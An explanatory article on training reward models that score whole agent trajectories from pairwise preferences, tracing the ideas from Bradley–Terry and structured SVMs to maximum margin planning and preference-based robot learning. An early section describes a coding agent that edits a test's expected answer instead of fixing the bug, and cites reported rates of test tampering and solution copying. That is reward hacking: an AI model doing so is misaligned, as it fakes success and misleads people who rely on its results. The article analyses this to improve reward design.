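# Learning reward models that score whole agent trajectories from preference data

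## Trajectories, scores and comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that gives a number to an AI system's output, with higher numbers for better work. Engineers build one when they have no formula for quality but have people, or other models, who can pick the better of two results. The best-known kind scores a single chatbot reply, while a reward model for agents scores a whole attempt at a task, which can include dozens of actions and everything each one returned.

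An agent is the system that attempts a task. At each step it receives an observation from its surroundings and responds with an action. The rule or model that chooses the action is its policy. In a coding agent, the policy is a language model, an action might be a shell command or a file edit, and the observation is whatever the computer prints in return. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) write it as τ = (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where q is the task and the actions a and observations o alternate. In the benchmark of tool-using agents that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built for *Aligning Agents via Planning*, trajectories range from 2 to 64 turns. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, and sometimes it is all a judge sees. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues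 (2017) showed people clips one to two seconds long.

### A repaired program and a repaired test

Suppose a coding agent must repair a program that takes a date and returns the date of the next day. Given 28 February 2028, the program returns 1 March, but the test expects 29 February. In trajectory A, the agent opens the date function, finds that it ignores leap years, corrects it and reruns the test, which passes. In trajectory B, the agent opens the test file, changes the expected answer to 1 March and reruns the test, which also passes.

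Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, traditionally assumes that the environment supplies a number for each step, called a step reward. The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its step rewards, and training tries to raise it. (Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Christiano and colleagues use the plain sum.) For the repair job, an obvious choice is a reward of 1 at the end if the test passes and 0 otherwise, which gives both A and B a return of 1.

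Some agents trained on rewards of this sort do what B does. The Qwen Team (2026) point out in *The Verification Horizon* that test-based rewards depend only on the final state of the code. They found test tampering in 3.69% of one of their own models' training attempts, and 47% of those attempts still counted as solved, compared with 60% overall. Tampering was rarer in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), where one of three commercial coding agents modified a test file once on 145 well-posed problems and the other two never did.

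Restoring the original test file before grading would catch B, but not an agent that finds and copies the published fix. The Qwen Team saw attempts to retrieve existing solutions in 4.32% of cases, with a success rate of 72%. A pass mark also cannot separate two attempts that both pass or two that both fail, as Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) object in *SWE-RM*. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses this by comparing trajectories to refine the test reward, but it keeps every passing attempt above every failing one. Under that rule, a comparison could rank B below A, but if the tests accept B, it would still rank above an honest attempt that failed.

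### Why people compare instead of scoring

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a better reward function by hand. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. People can recognise a clean table, but it is hard to define one as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the person wanted.

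Weighting the terms in a reward function is hard, even when someone has already chosen the right terms. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. One group saw only the returns their weights gave to example trajectories. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and landers trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. A second group also saw a score for agreement with an expert's preferences. They made 44 changes on average, and their landers landed on the pad 63% of the time. The groups had five and six members, so the exact rates mean little, but the results still suggest that reward design is difficult.

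People could instead rate each trajectory, say from 1 to 10. But even after careful training, different people use the scale differently, and the same person can use it differently on another day, according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017). Choosing the better of two trajectories doesn't require a consistent scale, so a judge who has forgotten what a 7 meant last week can still see that fixing the date function is better than editing the test.

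In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 people each, on tasks such as guessing ages from photographs and rating advertising slogans. Some participants gave numerical scores and others compared pairs. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted errors. Direct comparison had a lower error rate and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for those derived from scores. The gap was smaller for slogans, at 29% and 31%, though these figures count disagreements because slogans have no true answer.

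This does not always make comparison better. One comparison yields a single bit, much less than a rating from 0 to 100 can carry, and Shah and colleagues' analysis favours comparisons only when their noise is low enough to make up for that. The trade-off may be similar when the judges are language models. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found that a scale built from pairwise judgements agreed with human ratings of emotional responses to news 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scoring did. Some of that gain may come from the pairwise scale's pooling of five judges.

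Comparisons also can't show whether a trajectory is good, only whether it is better than another, however carefully they are made. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of animated gestures, gives the example of a poor method that reliably beats a very poor one. Similarly, B would probably win against an attempt that deletes the whole test suite.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores, researchers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them start from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item is its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the form that Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives for language models:

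P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Give A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The strengths are about 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39/10.11 is 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge picks A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 0.5. Chess players will know the idea from Elo ratings, as Christiano and colleagues note: a gap in points stands for a chance of winning.

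Training runs this backwards. The scores come from a neural network, and the data are preference pairs, each made of two trajectories for the same task and a label for the better one. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood,

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

averaged over all pairs. With scores of 2 and 1 and a label that favours A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the label favours B it is 1.31. An optimiser adjusts the network to bring the average down, which means raising the score of the better trajectory relative to the worse one. The push on the gap equals the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. It never falls quite to zero. The formula contains no margin, meaning no set amount by which A has to win; a pair in the right order just pulls its two scores apart more and more weakly.

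### What the scores leave open

Adding 100 to both scores gives A 102 and B 101, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. The loss depends only on score differences between trajectories for the same task, so both reward models fit the data equally well. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount f(x) that depends on the task x. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and have the same best policy in the usual training set-up, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from a starting model.

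So the shift is harmless within one task but matters when attempts from different tasks are compared. Suppose a second task has two attempts, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Someone who keeps the best two of all four attempts keeps A and the attempt that scored 1.5. Adding 3 to both scores on the second task changes none of the comparisons the model trained on, but A is no longer in the best two.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how much this matters in practice. They scored chatbot replies with six reward models and kept the top 30% across all prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average for other replies to the same prompt. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average human rating of the selected replies fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Somewhat surprisingly,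 the offsets that the loss leaves free had carried useful information, even in the three models trained on preference pairs, although nothing in the loss guarantees this. Training small models with an explicit target for each prompt's average rating improved selection across prompts, but a version without that target was slightly better at ranking within a prompt.

For the same reason, a score is not a probability of success. Applying the logistic function to A's score of 2 gives 0.88, but this is not an estimate of the chance that A fixed the program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step when such an estimate is needed. Another option is to train on labels that have an absolute meaning. Shum and colleagues use test results to train a language model to judge whether a coding trajectory solved its task, then use the probability of "yes"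 relative to "no" as the score.

### Sums, whole records and pairs

The score r(A) can be a sum of step rewards or a single output for the whole trajectory. Christiano and colleagues' network gives each step a number based on the observation and the action, and the score of a segment is the sum. Shum and colleagues' model takes in the entire trajectory and returns one number. Any sum over steps is also a score for the whole, but not every score for the whole can be written as a sum of step rewards. In trajectory B, one action does the damage, the edit to the test file, so a sum could work if that step got a large negative reward. But the same edit would be right if the task had been to correct a faulty test, and a step reward can reflect that only if its input includes the task. Other faults belong to no particular step, such as running the same search five times when any one of those searches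 was reasonable. However, step rewards could help show where a trajectory went wrong, which a single number can't, although many different sets of step rewards add up to the same totals.

A scorer can also be either pointwise, rating one trajectory at a time, or pairwise, comparing two side by side. The standard Bradley–Terry reward model trains on pairs but scores pointwise, because each trajectory goes through the network alone and only the loss combines the two scores. Ten attempts need ten pointwise scores, which always form a consistent order. Judging every pair takes 45 comparisons, and the results may be inconsistent with one another. A language model acting as a pairwise judge can also favour whichever trajectory comes first, so Wang and colleagues run such judges in both orders. The advantage of pairwise judging is that it shows differences directly. For example, it is harder to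 miss that trajectory B never touched the date function when trajectory A is there for comparison.

### Three uses for a score

The simplest use of a trajectory reward model is to rank finished attempts. In best-of-N selection, the agent makes several attempts at a task and the engineer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of scores within a task matters, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the choice. But the engineer pays for every attempt, including those that went wrong early.

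A score can instead guide the search during an attempt. Zou and colleagues sample several candidate actions at a step, score each one given the history so far, and execute the best. This requires scoring an unfinished trajectory whose outcome is still unknown.

The third use is training the policy itself. The score replaces the missing reward, and training updates the policy to produce trajectories that score higher. This is the most demanding use of a reward model, because the policy will also find trajectories that the model overrates. Shum and colleagues had two reward models that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but training went smoothly with only one of them and became unstable and collapsed with the other.

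### Assumptions to test

The early theory of learned scores took four things for granted, or worked on problems where they were roughly true.

1. Outputs can be searched. Some of the early methods trained by loss-augmented inference, a search for the wrong output with the highest sum of score and error. An algorithm can do that for routes on a map. Nobody can list the sessions a coding agent might produce.
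2. Quality splits over steps, so that adding up step rewards gives the worth of the whole.
3. One order fits all comparisons. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can agree with them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition: a Bradley–Terry score exists only if the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every such loop.
4. The record shows what matters. Cut the file edits out of the two trajectories, leave the last line of test output, and A and B are the same.

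## Structured prediction and maximum margin planning, 2001–2009

Much of the theory for scoring a whole output at once comes from research on language, handwriting and robot navigation in the 2000s. The outputs were the parts of speech in a sentence, the letters of a word or a route across a map, all far smaller than a coding agent's session. The data were also easier to learn from because each training example came with a correct output, so nobody had to compare two attempts. The task was to find a scoring function that ranked the correct output above all others.

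This is structured prediction, so named because the parts of an output depend on one another. A function φ(x, y) describes an input x and a candidate output y as a list of numbers, called features. A list of weights w, one per feature, turns them into a score:

score(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

The prediction is the output with the highest score (the argmax). Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005) illustrate this with parsing in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*. Each feature counts how often one grammar rule occurs in a parse tree, and the tree's score is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its rule's weight.

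Finding the argmax for an eight-letter word means choosing among 26⁸ possible spellings, about 209 billion. If the score is a sum of terms for single letters and neighbouring pairs, the Viterbi algorithm finds the best spelling after scoring fewer than 5,000 pairs. It works from left to right and keeps, for each possible letter at each position, only the best spelling that ends there. It can discard the rest because, of the letters chosen so far, only the latest affects the remaining terms. The method wouldn't work with a feature for whether the word is in the dictionary, since that depends on all eight letters at once.

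### Likelihoods and corrections

That leaves the weights. In *Conditional Random Fields*, Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira (2001) turn the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(w·φ(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(w·φ(x, y′)) over every possible output y′. With only two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Training raises the log-probability of the correct outputs. For each example, the gradient is the feature list of the correct output minus the average feature list of all outputs, weighted by their current probabilities. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, and for a chain of labels the same left-to-right trick that finds the argmax also computes Z(x).

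Some earlier models assigned probabilities one step at a time, which caused a fault that Lafferty and colleagues call label bias. Their example is a small network meant to distinguish "rib" from "rob". It branches at the r into one path for each word, and each path then has only one way forward. The probabilities of the transitions out of a state must add up to one, so a state with a single exit passes on all the probability it received, whether the next letter is i or o. The model therefore always picks the word that was more common in training. A conditional random field normalises once, over whole sequences, so a bad fit at the second letter can make the entire path improbable. In experiments on synthetic data, it usually made fewer errors than the step-by-step model.

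Collins, in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models* (2002), drops the probabilities. His structured perceptron finds the highest-scoring output under the current weights. It changes the weights only when that output is wrong, adding the features of the correct output and subtracting those of the wrong one, so any features the two share cancel out. If the perceptron tags "saw" as a noun in "the man saw the dog", the update adds 1 to the weight for "saw" as a verb and subtracts 1 from the weight for "saw" as a noun. It does the same for the three-tag patterns that differ, such as determiner–noun–verb against determiner–noun–noun.

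Collins also bounds the number of mistakes. Assume that some weight vector U of length 1 scores every correct output at least δ higher than any wrong one. Each mistake then raises w·U by at least δ. It also raises the squared length of w by at most R², where R is the largest distance between the features of a correct output and a wrong one. This limit holds because the wrong output scored at least as high as the correct one when the update happened. After k mistakes, kδ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√k, so k is at most R²/δ². The bound does not depend on the number of possible outputs, which matters a great deal for problems with billions of them.

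The perceptron had an error rate of 2.89% in part-of-speech tagging, against 3.28% for a standard maximum-entropy tagger. This improvement depended on Collins averaging the weights over the whole course of training. Without averaging, the error rate on development data was 3.68% instead of 2.93%, which is worse than the maximum-entropy tagger.

### A margin that grows with the error

The perceptron stops once the correct output is ahead, however slightly, and it treats all wrong outputs alike. A spelling with one wrong letter counts the same as one with eight. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, in *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (2003), instead require a lead in proportion to the number of wrong labels, so the correct spelling must beat a candidate with three wrong letters by three times as much as a candidate with one. (Some reward models for language models later brought back margins of this kind.)

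Tsochantaridis and colleagues allow any error function Δ(yᵢ, y) that is zero for the correct output yᵢ and positive for every other. The structured support vector machine, or structured SVM, solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − w·φ(xᵢ, y) ≥ Δ(yᵢ, y) − ξᵢ, for every example i and every output y.

The left side of the constraint is how far the correct output outscores the alternative, and Δ is the required margin. The slack ξᵢ is the shortfall allowed on example i, and C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalised. The term ½‖w‖² stops the optimiser from meeting every margin just by scaling up all the weights.

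For given weights, the smallest slack that satisfies all the constraints on an example is

ξᵢ = max over y of [Δ(yᵢ, y) + w·φ(xᵢ, y)] − w·φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

which is the hinge loss. It is zero when every margin holds and rises in a straight line as the worst one fails. The search for the maximum in this formula is loss-augmented inference. The hinge loss also puts a ceiling on the training error. If the model predicts a wrong output ŷ, then ŷ scores at least as high as yᵢ, so the loss is at least Δ(yᵢ, ŷ).

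Taskar and colleagues tested their method on about 6,100 handwritten words from 150 people, training on roughly 600 words at a time and testing on the rest. It had a 45% lower error rate per letter than conditional random fields. Most of that gain depended on cubic kernels, which let the margin method use combinations of pixels that were too numerous for the conditional random field. When both methods used the same simple features, the reduction was 16%, which is the fairer estimate of what the margin added. On web pages from four computer science departments, a margin-trained network made 40% fewer errors than a likelihood-trained one with the same features.

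### A near miss and a bad miss

The structured SVM above uses margin rescaling, which requires a larger margin over outputs with larger errors. Tsochantaridis and colleagues also propose slack rescaling, which keeps the required margin at 1 for every wrong output and multiplies any shortfall by that output's error.

The two can rank different wrong outputs as the worst. Suppose the correct output scores 3.0, wrong output A scores 2.5 with an error of 1, and wrong output B scores 1.0 with an error of 3.

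| | Correct output leads by | Error | Violation under margin rescaling | Violation under slack rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Output B | 2.0 | 3 | 3 − 2.0 = 1.0 | 3 × (1 − 2.0) = −3, so none |

Margin rescaling selects B, so the next update lowers the score of an output that was already far below both the correct output and A. Slack rescaling selects A, the only output that the model is at all likely to confuse with the correct one. Tsochantaridis and colleagues criticize margin rescaling because outputs with no prospect of being predicted can dominate training. But a wide gap between B and the correct output may be worthwhile if scores on new inputs are noisy and predicting B would be disastrous.

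Margin rescaling also depends on the units of error. If both errors are halved, to 0.5 and 1.5, neither output violates its margin any more. Under slack rescaling, A is still the output that violates the margin, and doubling C restores exactly the original problem. But slack rescaling usually makes the maximum harder to find. Margin rescaling adds the error to the score, so when both are sums over the same parts, the usual algorithm can find the maximum with slightly altered weights. Slack rescaling multiplies the two, so it usually needs a special-purpose search.

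The older methods would treat the same three outputs differently. The perceptron would make no update, because the correct output already has the highest score. A conditional random field gives the correct output a probability of 0.57, A 0.35 and B 0.08. Its update therefore lowers A's score about four and a half times as strongly as B's, and doesn't use the errors of 1 and 3.

### Adding constraints one at a time

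The structured SVM has one constraint for every wrong output, or about 209 billion per example for eight-letter words. Tsochantaridis and colleagues use a cutting-plane algorithm that handles only the constraints that turn out to matter. For margin rescaling, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Give each training example an empty working set of wrong outputs, and set all the weights to zero.
2. For the next example, run loss-augmented inference to find the output ŷ with the largest violation.
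3. Work out the current slack for that example, which is the largest violation among the outputs already in its working set, or zero if there is none.
4. If the violation of ŷ exceeds this slack by more than a tolerance ε, add ŷ to the working set and solve the optimisation problem again, using only the constraints in the working sets.
5. Go through all the examples in this way, and repeat until a full pass adds nothing.

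In the worked example, with an empty working set and a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm would add B because its violation of 1.0 exceeds the tolerance. It would then find new weights, with C setting the penalty for violating B's constraint. It would add A on a later pass if A's score were still too close to the correct output's.

When the algorithm stops, no constraint is violated by more than ε, including the billions it never added, because step 2 searched all of them and found no larger violation. Tsochantaridis and colleagues prove that the algorithm adds at most the larger of 2nΔ̄/ε and 8CΔ̄R̄²/ε² constraints, where n is the number of examples, Δ̄ the largest possible error and R̄ the largest distance between the features of a correct and a wrong output. Like Collins's bound, this one does not depend on the number of possible outputs.

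### A route as the output

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) applies the same method to robots that drive across open country. The robot's sensors describe each cell of a map by features such as slope and vegetation. To find the lowest-cost path, a planner such as the standard algorithm A* needs a cost for every cell. Engineers used to set these costs by hand, watch where the robot went and adjust them. Drawing the right route is often much easier than deciding what cost to assign to a patch of grass.

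Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward from someone's behaviour, but more than one reward can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every route optimal. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's apprenticeship learning (2004) avoids this problem by matching the expert's features instead of identifying the reward. If each step's reward is a weighted sum of its features, a path's return is the same weighted sum of the path's feature totals, such as its number of road cells and grass cells. A learner whose expected totals equal the expert's therefore earns the same expected return under any weights, including the unknown true ones.

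Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats. Once the margin is small enough, some mixture of the policies on the list performs almost as well as the expert.

Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn from routes on several maps, with different starts and goals, and to plan on maps the system had never seen. They also considered it a strong assumption that the expert is close to optimal for some reward and that a learner can match the expert's feature totals. Their method makes no claim about what the expert is really optimising. It looks for costs that make the planner reproduce the demonstrated routes, with a margin. In its simplest form, the loss for one demonstrated path p* is

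max over paths p of [w·f(p) + L(p)] − w·f(p*) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where f(p) holds the feature totals of path p and w·f(p) is its return, or minus its cost. L(p) is the error, for example the number of cells on p that the teacher did not visit. This is the hinge loss with a path as the output.

Both the return and the error add up cell by cell, so loss-augmented inference becomes ordinary planning on an altered map. The algorithm lowers the cost of every cell off the teacher's route by its error and runs the planner. It then moves the weights by the subgradient, which stands in for the gradient at points where the best path switches and the loss has a kink:

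w ← w − α[f(p̂) − f(p*) + λw]

Here p̂ is the path the planner found and α is the step size. Apart from the last term, this update differs from Collins's perceptron correction only in which path's features it subtracts. The perceptron subtracts those of the path with the highest return, while maximum margin planning subtracts those of the path with the highest sum of return and error.

Suppose a teacher's route crosses six road cells and a shortcut crosses four grass cells. If each road cell costs 1 and each grass cell costs 2, the routes cost 6 and 8, so the planner already chooses the road and a perceptron would not change the weights. But with a discount of 1 for each cell that the teacher avoided, the shortcut costs only 4, which is 2 less than the teacher's route, so the hinge loss is 2. A step of size 0.1, leaving out the λ term, lowers the cost of a road cell by 0.6 and raises the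 cost of a grass cell by 0.4. The routes now cost 2.4 and 9.6, and the loss is zero because the shortcut costs more than the teacher's route even after the discount, at 5.6.

With a constant step size, the weights approach the optimum quickly but may never get closer than a certain distance. They converge, though more slowly, if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Ratliff and colleagues also write the problem as a quadratic program that off-the-shelf software can solve. Many planning problems are too large for this approach because it needs a constraint for every state and action on every map, whereas the subgradient method needs only a fast planner.

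### What the planning experiments showed

The first experiment used a satellite image and a single demonstrated path. Costs learned from a path along a road made the planner follow roads in another part of the image, while costs learned from a path through woodland made it stay among trees. Both runs used the same features, five colour classes and smoothed versions of them, so the difference came entirely from the demonstration.

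In the second experiment, Ratliff and colleagues used laser scans from a helicopter and compared their method with two alternatives. One was a classifier that predicted the next cell from the current one. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly. This is not very surprising, because if errors were independent, even a classifier with 85% accuracy would get a 20-step route entirely right only about 4% of the time.

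In the other comparison, a trainer looked at the cost maps that maximum margin planning had produced, then labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from these labels. The result looked right but led to significantly worse routes. A planner adds up costs over long stretches of ground, so its routes depend on the balance between those costs, which is hard to judge by eye.

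This evidence is only suggestive. It consists mainly of pictures of typical routes and a graph of error on held-out terrain, and the researchers built the competing methods themselves. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) extended the method to learn new features during training and applied it to legged robots as well as outdoor vehicles.

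### Probabilities over routes

Experts are not perfectly consistent, and a taxi driver may take different streets on two identical trips. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for this by giving every route a probability. When actions have certain outcomes, the formula is

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z

with Z the sum over all routes to the goal. This is a conditional random field whose outputs are paths. Many distributions over routes match the expert's average feature totals, and this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the match. The gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the totals the model expects, so training stops when the two agree. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis, with features such as road type and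 number of lanes, and used it to recommend routes.

In the road and grass example, the returns are −6 and −8. If these are the only two routes, the probability of the road is exp(−6)/(exp(−6) + exp(−8)), or 0.88. This is again the Bradley–Terry model, with returns as the scores, and Christiano and colleagues later applied the same calculation to pairs of video clips. In maximum margin planning, the hinge subgradient keeps its full weight until the margin is met, then drops to zero. The likelihood gradient instead shrinks gradually as the road's lead grows and never reaches zero. In this example, it has 0.12 times the weight of the hinge subgradient.

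### What the guarantees need

The max-margin results rest on four conditions.

1. A known good output for every example. A preference pair doesn't guarantee one.
2. An error function that works on any output the search turns up, including ones that nobody has seen before. Counting wrong letters is easy, but it is much harder to say how wrong an arbitrary coding session is.
3. Features that split over parts, such as neighbouring letters or single map cells. For margin rescaling to use the same search, the error has to split in the same way.
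4. Exact search, both for prediction and for loss-augmented inference. (For open-ended text it isn't even clear that this is desirable, because the highest-scoring text can be a poor one.)

The third condition is a means to the fourth, because splitting over parts made exact search computationally feasible in almost every problem these researchers solved.

### Learning when the search is imperfect

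Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, examine which training guarantees still hold when exact search is infeasible. A greedy search considers only some of the possible outputs. The cutting-plane algorithm still stops in reasonable time, but it may stop because the search missed a violated constraint, so the solution can be wrong without any warning. A relaxed search covers every real output and some impossible ones, such as a document that half belongs to a category. Any constraint on a real output then holds to within the tolerance, and the upper bound on training error still holds if prediction uses the same relaxed search. However, the impossible outputs add constraints that can make the weights worse than they need to be.

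Their experiments assigned several labels at once to news articles, images and other items. Loopy belief propagation is an approximate method that sometimes ends up far from the best output. Training with it left 15.8% of labels wrong on the news articles, the same error rate as giving every article identical labels. Taking the better of belief propagation and greedy search at each step reduced the error to 4.5%. This was even lower than the 5.6% from exact search, so solving the training problem exactly does not guarantee the best results on new data.

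Finley and Joachims also deliberately degraded an exact search. When it returned outputs that scored about 90% as high as the best available, test error changed by less than one percentage point on the four real datasets but rose from 6.9% to 13.2% on one synthetic dataset. Moderate search errors seem to do little harm in many cases, but the theory gives no way to identify these cases in advance.

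Daumé and Marcu had already proposed making the search part of what the model learns. Their *Learning as Search Optimization* (2005) builds an output piece by piece and keeps a beam, a short list of the highest-scoring partial outputs. At each step, the algorithm checks whether any partial output in the beam can still lead to the correct answer. If none can, or if the search returns a wrong answer first, it updates the weights, replaces the beam with the correct partial outputs and continues. Training adjusts the weights to keep good candidates in the beam during this particular search, which is a more modest goal than ranking all possible outputs.

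The perceptron version has a mistake bound of the same form as Collins's, R²/γ², where γ is the margin. Both bounds assume that some weights can separate right from wrong, but here the existence of such weights depends on the search as well as the data. A problem that is separable with exact search may not be separable with a narrow beam.

Daumé and Marcu tested this on splitting sentences into phrases, a task where exact search is possible. They measured the F-score, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the system finds. With a beam of five, their large-margin version scored 94.3 after about two hours of training, while exact search scored 94.4 and took 20 hours. They also tested finding parts of speech and phrases together, which made exact search impractical. On that task, a beam of ten scored 94.4, compared with 93.9 for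 an earlier conditional random field with approximate inference.

Daumé and Marcu also varied the beam size separately in training and decoding. With a beam of one in both, the F-score was 93.9. Pairing a beam of one with a beam of five lowered it to 92.8 or 90.5, depending on which beam was used in training and which in decoding. Among beams of ten or more, mismatches made almost no difference. They suspect that much of what a model learns with a narrow beam is how to avoid search errors, and that this doesn't transfer to another beam size. The method also requires someone to be able to tell whether a partial output can still lead to the correct one. This is trivial for a sentence with known tags, but for a half-finished program repair it may be as hard as the repair itself.

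### When the margin gives the wrong answer

The hinge loss used in structured prediction has another weakness, which remains even with exact search and unlimited data. When one input has several plausible outputs, a good method should predict the one with the lowest expected error. A loss is consistent if minimising it always leads to that prediction. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022) show in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that the structured hinge loss is usually not consistent.

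Suppose that 40% of experts take route 1, 30% take route 2 and 30% take route 3, and that any route other than the expert's counts as an error of 1. The best prediction is route 1. Now give route 1 a lead of a over the other two, with a between 0 and 1. The hinge loss is 1 − a when the expert took route 1 and 1 + a when the expert took another, which averages to

0.4(1 − a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a.

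This average is lowest when a is zero, so the ideal solution scores all three routes the same and the preference for route 1 disappears. If 60% of experts took route 1, the average would be 1 − 0.2a and the lead would grow to 1, as it should. At 40%, a conditional random field still gives route 1 a lead of log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that, with more than two outputs, the hinge loss can be consistent only if the error function behaves like a particular kind of distance. Any three outputs must have a meeting point, possibly one of the three, such that the error between any two of them is the sum of their errors to that point. Distances along the branches of a tree satisfy this condition, and the researchers prove that the hinge loss is consistent for them. One such distance is the difference between two star ratings, where the tree is a single line. The condition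 fails if every wrong output counts as 1. It also fails if the error is the number of wrong letters, with an alphabet of 26, which is the error Taskar and colleagues used for handwriting.

For any error function that is a distance, the hinge loss is consistent as long as one output has a probability of at least one half for each input. Legible handwriting probably comes close to meeting this condition, so their good results are compatible with the hinge loss being inconsistent in general. The condition always holds when there are only two possible outputs, but it is much less likely to hold for a request that a coding agent could satisfy in fifty different ways.

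Nowak-Vila and colleagues propose a partial fix, the Restricted-Max-Margin loss. The ordinary hinge loss can be written as a maximum over all probability distributions on the outputs, and the new loss considers only distributions for which the labelled output would be the best prediction. It is consistent whenever the hinge loss is, and in some other cases, including the three routes above, but not for squared error. The existing Max-Min-Margin loss is consistent for every error function, but it is harder to compute because each evaluation has a minimisation nested inside the maximisation.

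## Learning from compared trajectories in robotics and games, 2011–2021

Maximum margin planning needs someone who can supply a good route. This is easy enough for a vehicle on a map, but demonstrating a robot arm's movement means specifying the position of the whole arm from start to finish. Designers of a swarm of small robots know what the swarm should achieve, but often not what each robot should do. Researchers therefore tried having the robots make the attempts and asking a person only which ones were better.

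### Ranking the robot's own attempts

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, repeat four steps. The robot runs a policy, an expert ranks the run against earlier ones, an algorithm fits a score to the ranking, and a search looks for a new policy that scores well and behaves differently from the old ones. To describe a run, the algorithm sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the fraction of time the robot spent in each. If μ is this list of fractions, the score is w·μ. For every run i that the expert ranks above a run j, the weights should satisfy

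w·μᵢ − w·μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ

with ½‖w‖² and the total slack as small as possible. This is the structured SVM with a worse run in place of a wrong output. The required margin is always 1, since nobody has said how much worse run j is. The score is also still a sum over steps, because each time step contributes the weight of its cluster.

A program supplied all the rankings in the experiments. In one experiment, a simulated robot with eight short-range infrared sensors had to cross a maze, and the simulated expert preferred whichever run came closer to the target or reached it sooner. With a learned score to filter out unpromising policies, the robot reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average. The same kind of search needed 140 when it used the expert's preferences directly. The speed-up disappeared when Akrour and colleagues fitted the score to the weights of the robot's neural network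 instead of to what the robot did. But on a small grid world, a search that ignored the expert and only tried new behaviours found the best policy first, after about 20 attempts instead of 30.

Ranking whole runs is slow. To reduce the number of rankings, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag added active learning in *APRIL* (2012), so that the algorithm picks which attempts to show. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the expert compare short segments instead of whole runs. The two segments in each comparison start from the same state and, in most tasks, are only 10 or 20 steps long.

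Their model of the expert has no reward function. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the segment closer to what that policy would have done:

P(i preferred to j) = Φ((dⱼ − dᵢ)/σ)

where d is a segment's expected distance from the target policy's behaviour, σ is the noise in the expert's judgement and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same S shape as the logistic function. With distances of 2 and 3 and σ = 1, the expert picks the closer segment 84% of the time. The algorithm uses the answers to maintain a sample of plausible target policies.

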